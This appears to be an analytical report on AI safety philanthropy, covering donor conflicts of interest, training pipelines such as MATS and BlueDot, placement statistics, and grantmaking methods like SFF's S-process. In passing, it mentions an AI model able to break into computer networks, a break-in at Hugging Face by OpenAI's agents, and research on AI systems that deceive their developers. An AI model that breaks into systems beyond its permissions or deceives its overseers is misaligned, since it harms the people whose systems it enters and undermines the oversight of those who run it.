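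A broader defence is that governments need the help. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that officials are so far behind on AI that they often do not know what questions to ask. Chilukuri was defending a role for industry, but the point applies equally to fellows. This lack of expertise also makes the critics' concern more serious, because whoever selected and paid the only person in an office who understands AI has more influence than they would if the office had five such people.

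Horizon describes its donors, like its fellows, as ideologically diverse, but public records cannot confirm this. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, shows $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million (39%). Another $14 million, almost half the total, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, so outsiders cannot see who recommended those grants. Horizon could settle whether its donors are diverse by naming the people behind these grants, if they agreed.

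The AI industry's political spending is now much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to dark money groups, which hide their donors, before the 2026 midterm elections. The donors disagree about AI policy. They include Anthropic, which wants more safeguards, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm prefers industry-friendly federal rules.

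The companies' support for safeguards has also drawn criticism. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws that would require outside tests of the most advanced models and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may welcome expensive requirements because smaller rivals will struggle to meet them.

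The 2023 complaint was almost the reverse, that donors' priorities would spare big companies from regulation. Both objections rest on a reasonable suspicion that policy shaped by people close to the industry will favour it. But we can't tell whether a law is good from who supports it. For instance, a testing requirement that applies only to a few very large developers would do little to keep small competitors out.

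### Donors who own part of an AI company

The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI, and nearly all its wealth depends on that stake. The stake is valued at $167 billion, so a law that reduced OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.7 billion. That is more than the total of all the grants it approved in the eight months to December.

The Foundation formally controls OpenAI because it appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but nearly the same people sit on both boards. According to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also has a vote on the company's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a director of both. Kolter chairs the committee that can delay the release of a model. OpenAI says a second director will join him as a nonvoting observer within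 a year.

The conflict of interest is unlikely to distort a grant for respirators. It matters more for work that could cost OpenAI money, such as research on making developers pay for the harm their models cause. A foundation could avoid such subjects and still run an excellent biosecurity programme, and nobody would notice the omission from its list of grants. Outsiders will be able to judge whether the foundation funds work that is unwelcome to OpenAI only after it names its resilience grantees.

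Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund raises a different problem, because the company owns the fund outright. The fund is a limited liability company, so it has no minimum payout and few disclosure duties. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, pointed out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that Anthropic could take the money back.

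The form has some advantages. It would let the fund pay individuals directly, which an ordinary charity could not do in the same way, and Anthropic has said it might make payments to "specific populations". Anthropic also gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so it has not yet had a tax benefit for a gift it might never complete. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share* were divided between cautious welcome and suspicion. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, thought the announcement was closer to an intention than an act. Gary Marcus, a prominent AI critic, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reported that Sacks was also sceptical, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether the arrangement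 would serve the public.

Anthropic owns the fund, so control of the fund depends on who controls Anthropic, and that power is divided. The seven co-founders together direct 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, but that vote elects only three of the seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, a majority, and Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

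This is a meaningful but limited check on the founders. The trustees choose their own successors, and their job is to oversee a company, of which the fund is a small part. Nobody outside Anthropic has an announced right to object if the fund gives nothing or favours projects that suit the company. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes a similar weakness in the company's wider mission, since Anthropic has broad leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. DeVaan, who has studied the giving of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies cannot be responsible for defining their own charitable mandate.

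Anthropic has ruled out lobbying and political donations by the fund. This keeps charitable money out of politics, but the company can still pay for political work from its other accounts, as it does with Public First Action. Canelakes reported in late November that Anthropic would publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

### What the safeguards remove

Manifund reports that, from October 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures will by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. Coefficient wants its AI policy funding to be independent of any financial interest in companies the policy would affect. The sums are large enough to matter, because Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

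Coefficient still has a small indirect interest in the donated shares because it is a major funder of the Against Malaria Foundation. In August, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced that it would provide $212 million of a joint $276 million grant to the charity. If the shares rose sharply, the charity would need less of Coefficient's money, which Coefficient could then spend elsewhere. That is a much weaker incentive than a direct profit. The larger gaps are that the policy is a default, which allows exceptions, and that it does not cover AI shares that donors or staff hold privately.

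Astralis deals with the conflict by restricting who can donate. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties that are active in AI policy. It also says that none of its donors dominates. A group that criticises an AI company can therefore take Astralis's money without worrying that the company's staff supplied it. Manifund's description of the rule does not mention investors, so someone with a large holding of AI shares could apparently still give.

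Because of this independence, Astralis cannot accept any of the billions of dollars in shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged. If those pledges become the field's main source of funds, grantees elsewhere will have a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even if no donor asks them to. Having a few funders that refuse the money would then be more valuable, though they could support only a small part of the work.

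Another approach is to let outsiders choose the grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used twelve part-time recommenders in 2026, two of them anonymous. It also consulted a panel of nine outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Four of the nine have been publicly named, including FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. FAR.AI has itself received SFF money, so at least one adviser is not a complete outsider. Applicants cannot check the unnamed panel members for conflicts of interest.

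When other people select the grants, it is harder for a donor to reward friends or steer money towards a company, but the donor usually still makes the final decision. SFF's panel gives non-binding opinions, and the organisation that runs the process admitted that it had not forwarded some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. Outside judges also have no say over how much a donor gives or which subjects are eligible. The UK government's Alignment Project is stronger in one respect, because a public body selects the projects, though its corporate backers could still decline to contribute again.

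Publishing grants is the easiest safeguard, but funders do it unevenly. Manifund publishes every grant on its own platform. SFF names the recipients it recommends, and Coefficient's searchable database has some very large omissions. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has itemised so little that Manifund's grants database accounts for only 9% of the fund's estimated $47 million in giving.

A complete list of grants would let journalists and rival applicants spot a grant to a director's friend or a think tank that depends on one donor. But a donor's financial interest would be most likely to show in what the list leaves out: the proposals that the funder rejected, and the ones that nobody submitted because they expected a refusal. A foundation could publish rejected policy proposals with the applicants' permission, or ask an outside reviewer to read a sample in confidence.

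## Have grants built a field, and what kind of field?

Many AI safety grants pay for people who have not yet worked in the field. Funders hope these people will stay and that a few will start organisations that employ others.

### From a first course to a new organisation

Suppose Ruth, a software engineer at an insurance company, reads about an AI model that can break into computer networks and wants to work on the problem.

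1. Ruth takes an introductory course from BlueDot Impact. It takes 25 to 40 hours in total, so she can fit it in after work. She pays nothing, because donors such as Coefficient Giving support BlueDot.
2. She decides to change careers, and BlueDot awards her a career transition grant of $60,000 to replace her salary while she studies and looks for openings. BlueDot also offers introductions and regular check-ins, and expects her to commit full-time, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*.
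3. Ruth wins a place at MATS, a 12-week fellowship in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor. MATS gives her a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 for computing, and housing and meals. Coefficient has funded MATS too.
4. A nonprofit lab hires her. Her first salary in the field comes out of the lab's own grant, which may again be from Coefficient, as Redwood Research's is.
5. Two years later, Ruth wants to build software that detects dangerous behaviour by AI agents. She applies to Project Tailwind, Coefficient's programme for founders, and receives $1 million. The programme's smallest grants range from $200,000 to $2 million.
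6. The software works, so she asks for follow-on funding. Tailwind's next range is $2–20 million, and its largest grants could exceed $200 million.

Few applicants get into AI safety research programmes. MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applications (MATS, 2026). Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

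Coefficient used to run career transition grants, but handed them to BlueDot in September 2026 with a grant to support the work. BlueDot's career grants start at about $20,000, while its Rapid Grants go up to $20,000 and take about 15 minutes to apply for. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, so most must have been for small projects, events or travel, and relatively few can have replaced a salary.

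Project Tailwind tries to fix a different shortage, that of promising applications. Coefficient Giving wrote before the launch that neither it nor other funders receive them for most of the activities they would like to support. Its examples include technology for verifying international AI treaties and better systems for reporting AI incidents. Coefficient therefore designs the missing organisation, looks for a suitable founder and tries to persuade that person to take the money. It thinks many good candidates work at AI companies. Tailwind opened in September 2026, so it is too early to judge the organisations it funds.

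### What the placement figures measure

MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. The best-documented evidence for this kind of figure is a 2024 survey answered by 72 people, 46% of the alumni of MATS's first four programmes. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and 29% did alignment research independently, so the combined 78% includes many people without an employer.

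The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the missing 54% worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it.

LinkedIn profiles avoid part of this problem. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* collected 647 profiles from nine fellowships and also found that about 80% were in AI safety. But Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement without a formal definition, and asks readers to treat it as a rough indication. People who left the field may also have removed the fellowship from their profiles.

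BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is one of the more informative studies because it compares the same people before and after the course. Of the 342 people admitted, only 18 were working on AI safety at the start. By early 2024, BlueDot counted 123, using a survey and public profiles. That is 36% of those admitted, though BlueDot gives 37%.

BlueDot judged that 85 of the 105 additional people already wanted to enter the field and that the course only sped them up or made them more effective. The other 20 had shown no interest in an AI safety career when they applied, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £150,000 in total, which is £7,500 for each of those 20. That is cheap if BlueDot's judgement is right, although it excludes any later fellowships and grants they needed.

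The newest figure comes from Kairos (2026), which supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large part-time research programme. Kairos had an AI agent search for past participants in full-time AI safety roles, then checked each result by hand. It found around 80 and argues that many of them got their start mainly because of Kairos, partly because they had not taken part in any other programme.

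| Programme | Reported result | People counted | Period | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 78% in alignment work | 72 survey respondents (46% of alumni) | Programmes from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, surveyed in 2024 | None |
| Nine fellowships (Clay) | About 80% in AI safety | 647 LinkedIn profiles | All years up to the search | None |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | From 5% to 36% in AI safety | All 342 people admitted | 2022 to early 2024 | The same people beforehand |
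| BlueDot, current courses | 25% in "impactful roles" | Graduates, number not given | Within six months | None |
| Kairos | About 80 people in full-time roles | Past participants, total not given | Since mid-2024 | None |

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. It warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, so it treats the results as an upper bound. The employment figures are also hard to use because MATS's breakdown by cohort does not match its summary. The answers about how the programme helped are more useful. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 mentions), but a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference together had 75. Much of the benefit of MATS may come from helping employers recognise people who were already able.

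### What would the alumni have done otherwise?

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published results with a comparison group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. AI Safety Camp, a small programme, was the exception in commissioning an outside assessment and publishing it in full.

In MATS's own survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend, which makes the gap more serious. People that motivated might well have entered the field without the program, in which case a high placement rate largely reflects whom MATS admits rather than the effect of the program.

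Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. Suppose 80% of the 60 lowest-scoring people admitted to a programme work in AI safety 18 months later, and so do 65% of the 60 highest-scoring people it rejected. The programme's effect on these borderline applicants would then be about 15 percentage points, far less than the 80% on its website. Programmes already have the application scores, and employment is often public. BlueDot could have tracked its 108 unsuccessful applicants from 2022 in the same way.

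MATS's Ryan Kidd replied that the programme exists mainly to get people into safety careers sooner, and that many would get there eventually without it. He argued that a randomised trial would waste scarce mentors' time when powerful AI may be only a few years away. This is a reasonable objection to a trial, but a study of past applicants would take no mentor's time, and it could compare how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find a first job.

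An organiser at ML4Good, another training programme, raised a better objection. Its staff run a course of 15 people mostly for the best three, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparing borderline applicants would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true of getting a job, but founding an organisation can depend on meeting the right person at the right time. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the programme. One such case could justify several years of a programme's budget.

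Even a perfect study of applicants would not show whom the employer would have hired otherwise. If Ruth takes a job that an equally good candidate would have filled, the field gains at most a quicker search. This could well happen with junior researchers. Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, while MATS concluded from 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders that a lack of senior people to supervise junior researchers was holding organisations back. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field was shorter of people who can run projects than of researchers. Grants for founders and managers may therefore add more than another junior fellowship would, though nobody has published the hiring data needed to check this.

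Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. In a separate review of grants to careers programmes across all its causes, Coefficient Giving modelled an average social return of roughly 5,500 times the money spent, and called the estimates early and uncertain. It also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, so some of the inputs must be weak.

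### How many people work on AI safety?

The latest detailed count, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time workers, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. The same author estimated that there were 400 in 2022, 300 technical and 100 non-technical, so the total grew by about 40% a year.

The count is an estimate, based on organisations' websites, of how many of their staff work on AI safety. The organisations were found through web searches and an AI research tool. A curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 gives a long-run growth rate of 21% a year.

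The technical total is probably too low overall, because it leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. Some errors inflate it, such as listing Apart Research twice.

The estimate of a fivefold rise in non-technical work is less reliable. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 people on the 2025 list, almost three times the total estimate for 2022. Some of these organisations have certainly hired since then, but part of the increase probably comes from counting more organisations, such as university institutes that study AI ethics broadly.

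BlueDot now writes that "a few thousand" people are working to make AI go well, which could reflect continued growth or a looser definition. Either way, fellowships will turn out about twice as many people in 2026 as were in the entire field at the September 2025 count. Some people will be counted more than once, since 11% of the alumni in Clay's data went on to another fellowship. Still, unless employers grow very fast, many of the rest will not find a job.

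### Did the grants cause the growth?

AI also became famous during the same years. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 in one round to 6,000 in another six months later in 2026. Many applicants told Kairos that recent news, such as the release of Claude Mythos or the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had prompted them to apply. Kairos saw more weak applications, but also more strong ones. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in 2025 that progress in AI had itself greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety.

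Donors did not pay for all the new jobs either. Government bodies such as the European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, and teams at companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ more than a fifth of the people in the 2025 count. Philanthropic money helped train some of those people, but without them governments would probably still have hired others after ChatGPT spread around the world.

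The timing of the field's growth is some evidence that grants helped build it. Technical AI safety began to grow quickly around 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made the subject prominent. Few other funders would then pay a young researcher to study the risks of systems that did not yet exist. The field probably could not have made use of the later wave of interest without the courses, mentors and offices that donors had already paid for. Grants probably mattered most before 2022, when little else was drawing people in, and since then have mainly determined how many interested people could find a place in the field.

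### What happened in earlier fields

Foundations have tried to build fields before. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2017, Luke Muehlhauser, who now leads Coefficient's AI governance grantmaking, concluded that most of the obvious methods, including fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, have been tried and often work. AI safety funders have used nearly all of these methods.

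The individual cases are less reassuring than that conclusion. The John A. Hartford Foundation spent decades and hundreds of millions of dollars on training and research in the care of older people. This helped make geriatrics an academic specialty in the United States, but the country still has far fewer geriatricians than its ageing population needs, partly because other branches of medicine pay better. AI safety has a similar problem when companies offer its researchers far more money to make AI more capable.

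Molecular nanotechnology went wrong in another way. Its early advocates imagined tiny machines that could assemble objects atom by atom. When the US government began spending heavily on nanotechnology in 2000, most of the money went to chemists and materials scientists with more conventional projects, some of whom considered the original idea impossible. The advocates' programme failed even though the word "nanotechnology" caught on. Counting AI safety workers could miss a similar failure if many of the new jobs consist of making commercial chatbots more polite.

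It is also hard to judge how much credit a donor deserves when a cause succeeds. The historian Benjamin Soskis, who has written case studies for Open Philanthropy, examined philanthropy's part in passing the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Atlantic Philanthropies had put more than $25 million into a campaign for health reform, but the law also had the support of a determined president and large majorities in Congress, so the campaign's contribution can't be cleanly separated from theirs. The conservative legal movement is an easier case, because donors such as the Olin Foundation supported its scholars and student networks for years before it had much power. Donors' contribution to AI safety seems easier to judge before 2020, when the field looked more like the legal movement, than today, when it looks more like health reform.

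### One funder at every stage

Coefficient's money could support Ruth at every stage of her career. It helps pay for her course, transition grant and fellowship, and may also pay for her salary and her new organisation. She might deal with five organisations without noticing that they share a donor.

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund showed how badly a donor's failure can hurt a field that relies on it. The fund started in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues, and by September had committed about $160 million to AI safety, biosecurity and other causes. On 10 November its entire staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy the next day.

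Grantees who had given up jobs or signed leases found that the commitments they had relied on were worth very little. Money already received was also at risk. In 2023 the managers of the bankrupt exchange FTX went to court for records of $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply for replacement funding, which helped them but left the field more dependent on the one large donor that remained.

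Coefficient is much less likely to collapse within a week, since Good Ventures is an established foundation and does not keep its wealth on a cryptocurrency exchange. The more plausible danger is that Coefficient's priorities change. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and aims to have 18 by the end of the year, supported by a two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient. If Coefficient decided in 2028 that university groups were no longer worth supporting, few other donors could replace a grant of that size.

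Dependence also affects what organisations try to do. When Kairos announced the grant, it thanked Coefficient for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind its new plans. An experienced funder may well improve a young organisation's strategy, but if the same staff advise most of the training programmes, those programmes will all repeat any mistake the staff make about which skills the field needs.

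Concentrated funding can also be faster. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation, and a committee of ten foundations would struggle to decide that quickly. Smaller funders can provide some independence from Coefficient. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start new organisations, offers career transition grants of up to $500,000 and reports having supported 200 such moves, according to Manifund. The new money from Anthropic's employees could further reduce the reliance on Coefficient, though it brings its own conflict of interest.

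### When alumni join the AI companies

Many training programmes promote themselves by naming the AI companies where their alumni work. These jobs are a success if the alumni make the companies' models safer, but a problem if they mainly help the companies build more powerful ones.

Few alumni seem to have openly moved from safety to capabilities work. In MATS's 2024 survey, 1.4% of respondents (one person) said they worked on AI capabilities, and including two late replies would raise this to 4.1%. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of fellows, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Both figures depend on how people describe their own jobs, and a safety team's work can also make a product easier to sell.

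A reader's objection to Kairos's expansion rests on that second possibility. Suppose AI companies need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers. High salaries make capabilities researchers easy to find, so safety researchers are the bottleneck. A charity that trains one more safety researcher would then let a company use nine more capabilities researchers, and AI would advance faster.

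An organiser of a university AI safety group answered that safety is so neglected that training one safety researcher would be worthwhile even if it meant accidentally training one capabilities researcher too. This only partly answers the objection, which is about how people who stay in safety work help companies release models sooner, not about how many move to capabilities work. The objection holds only if companies slow down when they lack safety staff. If they would release their models anyway, an extra safety researcher improves safety without speeding up releases.

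The argument became much more public in October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His appeal followed the resignations of the head of OpenAI's safety reports and of an Anthropic researcher who said neither company was acting responsibly. If Bengio is right, a programme's best graduates usually go to the wrong employers, and donors should pay for more jobs elsewhere.

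The case for staying is that somebody will do these jobs, and the companies would be more dangerous if nobody inside them cared about the risks. Staff also work directly with the strongest models, which outside researchers may not be able to use. A mass departure could leave people both inside and outside the companies worse informed, but a few well-known people can alert the public by leaving without doing much harm to the work inside. Project Tailwind makes either choice less drastic, because a researcher who leaves can now apply for several million dollars to continue the work independently.

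### A field that thinks alike?

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat and colleagues made the main sociological criticism of the field in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They argue that communities interested in effective altruism (using evidence to do the most good), longtermism (giving great weight to the far future) and existential risk have merged into one group that decides together what counts as knowledge about AI safety.

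They examined four places where this happens: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. Career advisers send people towards the problems the community already considers most important, and forecasts make those problems seem urgent. Funders then pay for research on them, and the next group of students reads the resulting papers. Members who move into companies, universities and government bring the community's assumptions with them. Harms that other scholars study, such as discrimination by automated systems or surveillance at work, can continue to get little attention without anyone deciding to exclude them.

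Parts of this description fit the programmes of 2026. The university organiser who defended Kairos said that it screens strongly for applicants who care about making AI go well. That is sensible for a charity with a mission, but it also removes some of the people most likely to question the mission. Kairos is now building Talent Commons, a shared database of applicants and participants for organisations across the field. Candidates can see their profiles and opt out, but if many employers come to rely on the database, one programme's opinion of a candidate could affect their applications throughout the field.

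The simplest reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Ahmed and colleagues explain why certain people came to worry about AI systems that deceive their developers, but only experiments can show whether the systems do so. That worry now has more experimental support than it had when the first grants were made.

The community also disagrees internally more than the criticism implies. Kidd points to a serious dispute over whether training chatbots on human feedback, one of the field's best-known techniques, has reduced risk or merely made AI easier to sell. Newcomers may also be more varied than before. Only 12% of the fellows in Clay's data had previously done another AI safety fellowship, though the true share may be higher because people often leave junior programmes off LinkedIn.

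These replies answer the charge that the field's beliefs are unfounded better than the charge that its funding is narrow. Disputes between alignment researchers don't show that funders support work on other questions. Humanity AI will pay people to study other questions about AI, but mostly in separate organisations. A donor who wanted these people and alignment researchers to test each other's assumptions could pay for research that they design together, or fund a few fellowships each year for capable critics who would fail the usual screening.

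## How do funders choose what to support?

A funder has to choose a problem before it can choose between applicants. Many AI safety donors use a test from effective altruism, which asks whether a problem is important, neglected and tractable. Each word has a fairly exact meaning:

- Importance is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people would solve with 1% more resources.
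- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources.

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness gives the good an extra dollar does. Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to estimate. An extra $1 million raises spending by 2% in a field that spends $50 million a year, but by only 0.02% in a $5 billion field. If the problems are equally important and tractable, the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

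By the same arithmetic, AI safety is a less obvious choice than it used to be. Another $1 million would have increased Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building by 0.6% in 2024, but would increase them by about 0.1% in 2026. The extra million now does about a sixth as much good, unless AI risk has become easier to reduce or, as Coefficient argues, more urgent.

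Importance depends more on a donor's values and forecasts. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives this century by how good the future would be if it did. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of its potential. Making survival certain would then raise the estimate by a quarter, while doubling what the civilisation achieves would double it. Forethought concludes that improving the future is about as high a priority as ensuring survival. A donor who agrees could apply the usual test and still fund quite different work from a donor focused on survival.

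### Betting on a few large successes

Most AI safety funders also practise hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a spin-off from the Long-Term Future Fund, compares this approach to venture capital in *Our grantmaking process*. It gives the example of a niche policy proposal that governments will probably ignore but that could have an outsized effect if one of them adopted it.

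Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $500,000, and each has an independent 5% chance of doing $50 million worth of good. On average, one grant succeeds and the funder gets $50 million of good for $10 million. But there is a 36% chance that all 20 fail. A careful funder with bad luck would then have the same record as a careless one, so a funder can use hits-based giving to excuse poor choices for years.

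The ARM Fund also acknowledges a limit to the comparison with venture capital. An investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do harm, for instance by speeding up AI progress or making a dangerous product look safe. The fund therefore tries to screen out grants that are too likely to do harm.

The fund's voting rule may also screen out some hits. One fund manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others can add their own scores, and the grant passes if the average is above a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. If the threshold is 2.5, a proposal that everyone scores 3 passes, but one that gets a 5 from one manager and a 1 from each of two others fails, with an average of 2.3. An unusual idea with a small chance of great success might well get such divided scores.

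### Finding the grants

Funders find projects in several ways, and the choice affects who has a realistic chance of getting money.

| Method | Who decides | On what information | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff investigation | The funder's employees | Their own research, conversations, knowledge of past grants | 12 days for one recent Coefficient grant |
| Request for proposals (RFP) | Employees or outside reviewers | Written proposals on a stated subject | Up to three months for Coefficient's open calls |
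| Regrantor | One person with a budget | Personal knowledge of the people and the subject | About a week at one fund on Manifund |
| Founding an organisation | Employees, who also recruit the leader | The funder's own view of what is missing | No usual time |
| S-process | Part-time recommenders and the donors | Applications, notes and debate | About five months at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) |

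Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research. Its staff can follow a grantee for years and hear things that nobody would put in a public application. But the funder may never notice people outside its network. Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not reply to most of the proposals it receives, according to Manifund.

An RFP lets people the funder doesn't know apply, but someone has to read their applications. In mid-2026, grantmaking.ai, a public database of projects seeking money, ran a $1 million round that drew 581 applications and funded 33 of them. It also used the round to look for new grantmakers. The organisers wrote in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* that they would give $100,000 in grantmaking budgets to the people who left the best comments on applications.

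Regrantors get a budget from a donor and make grants on their own judgement, so they can decide quickly and back ideas that a committee would reject. On Manifund, the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund, which has $500,000 and mainly makes grants of $25,000 to $150,000. SFF has about 40 "speculators", each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000 for grants that cannot wait for its annual round.

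A funder can also decide that an organisation ought to exist and recruit someone to lead it, as Coefficient does through Project Tailwind. This fills gaps that no applicant has noticed, but it takes far more staff time per dollar. Grantmakers will also find it harder to be sceptical of a project they thought of, led by a founder they chose, than of a stranger's proposal.

### How the S-process divides money

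SFF uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process". For each applicant, recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do, instead of proposing a single sum. An algorithm then uses these estimates to calculate the grants.

A donor has $300,000 and trusts two recommenders, Ana and Ben, equally, so each controls $150,000. The three applicants are a lab that tests AI models, a policy group and a training course. Ana and Ben score the value of each successive $50,000 that an applicant might receive.

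| Applicant | Ana: first, second, third $50,000 | Ben: first, second, third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | 10, 8, 5 | 8, 5, 3 |
| Policy group | 6, 4, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Training course | 3, 2, 1 | 10, 7, 4 |

The scores fall because an applicant spends its first money on its best plans. Ana and Ben now take turns giving $50,000 to the applicant with whom it would do the most good by their own scores, given the money each applicant already has.

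1. Ana funds the lab (10).
2. Ben funds the course (10).
3. Ana funds the lab again (8).
4. Ben funds the course again (7).
5. Ana switches to the policy group, because its first $50,000 (6) is now worth more to her than the lab's third (5).
6. Ben funds the course a third time (4).

The course gets $150,000, the lab $100,000 and the policy group $50,000. If the donor trusted Ana more and gave her $200,000 of the budget, she would make one more choice and Ben one fewer, which would move $50,000 from the course to the lab.

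In the real process, recommenders draw curves and revise them after discussing the applicants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, to show how valuable it is to follow each one's advice, and can adjust the final grants. SFF also adds a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which uses the average of everyone's scores. Averaging Ana's and Ben's scores would favour the lab, because they both like it, and would give it $150,000 and the course $100,000.

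The S-process lets one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that no other recommender wants, unlike a rule based on average scores. In 2025, SFF recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The three recommenders on one panel accounted for about 97% of that amount, and the six on the main panel accounted for $46,000.

The method also makes it easy to work out what a larger budget would fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reran the algorithm with an extra $5 million and published the results for other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

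One weakness is that recommenders can save their own budget by hiding their enthusiasm for a project they expect someone else to fund. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has been an SFF recommender four times, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that this is hard to do without the other participants noticing.

### The 2026 round

SFF divides its recommenders into a main panel and two smaller ones, the Freedom and Fairness tracks. For 2026, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) told applicants to expect $10–20 million from the main track and $2–4 million from each of the others, or $14–28 million in all, but it eventually recommended $63 million.

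| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main track | $10–20 million | $13.5 million |
| Freedom track | $2–4 million | $31.2 million |
| Fairness track | $2–4 million | $8.0 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | None | $10.4 million |

Dustin Moskovitz's arrival as a second donor only partly explains why the total exceeded the estimate, since Jaan Tallinn's share alone was $34.1 million, more than the top of the estimate. The Freedom track's total is also a weaker measure of support for freedom than its name suggests. In 2025 the track's recommenders directed $14 million, yet applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million from all the recommenders combined. The donors probably just trusted the track's recommenders.

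Applicants welcomed the surprise, but it didn't help them much with planning. One recommender described the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique published before the donors had decided. Because the donors set the budget last, even the recommenders had little idea how much anyone would get. Applicants waited about five months for an answer.

SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work. One task gave them an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or around 20 seconds each. The critic read no application in full, and many recommenders relied on AI summaries. Some also drew curves that did not match their views. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until the critic objected.

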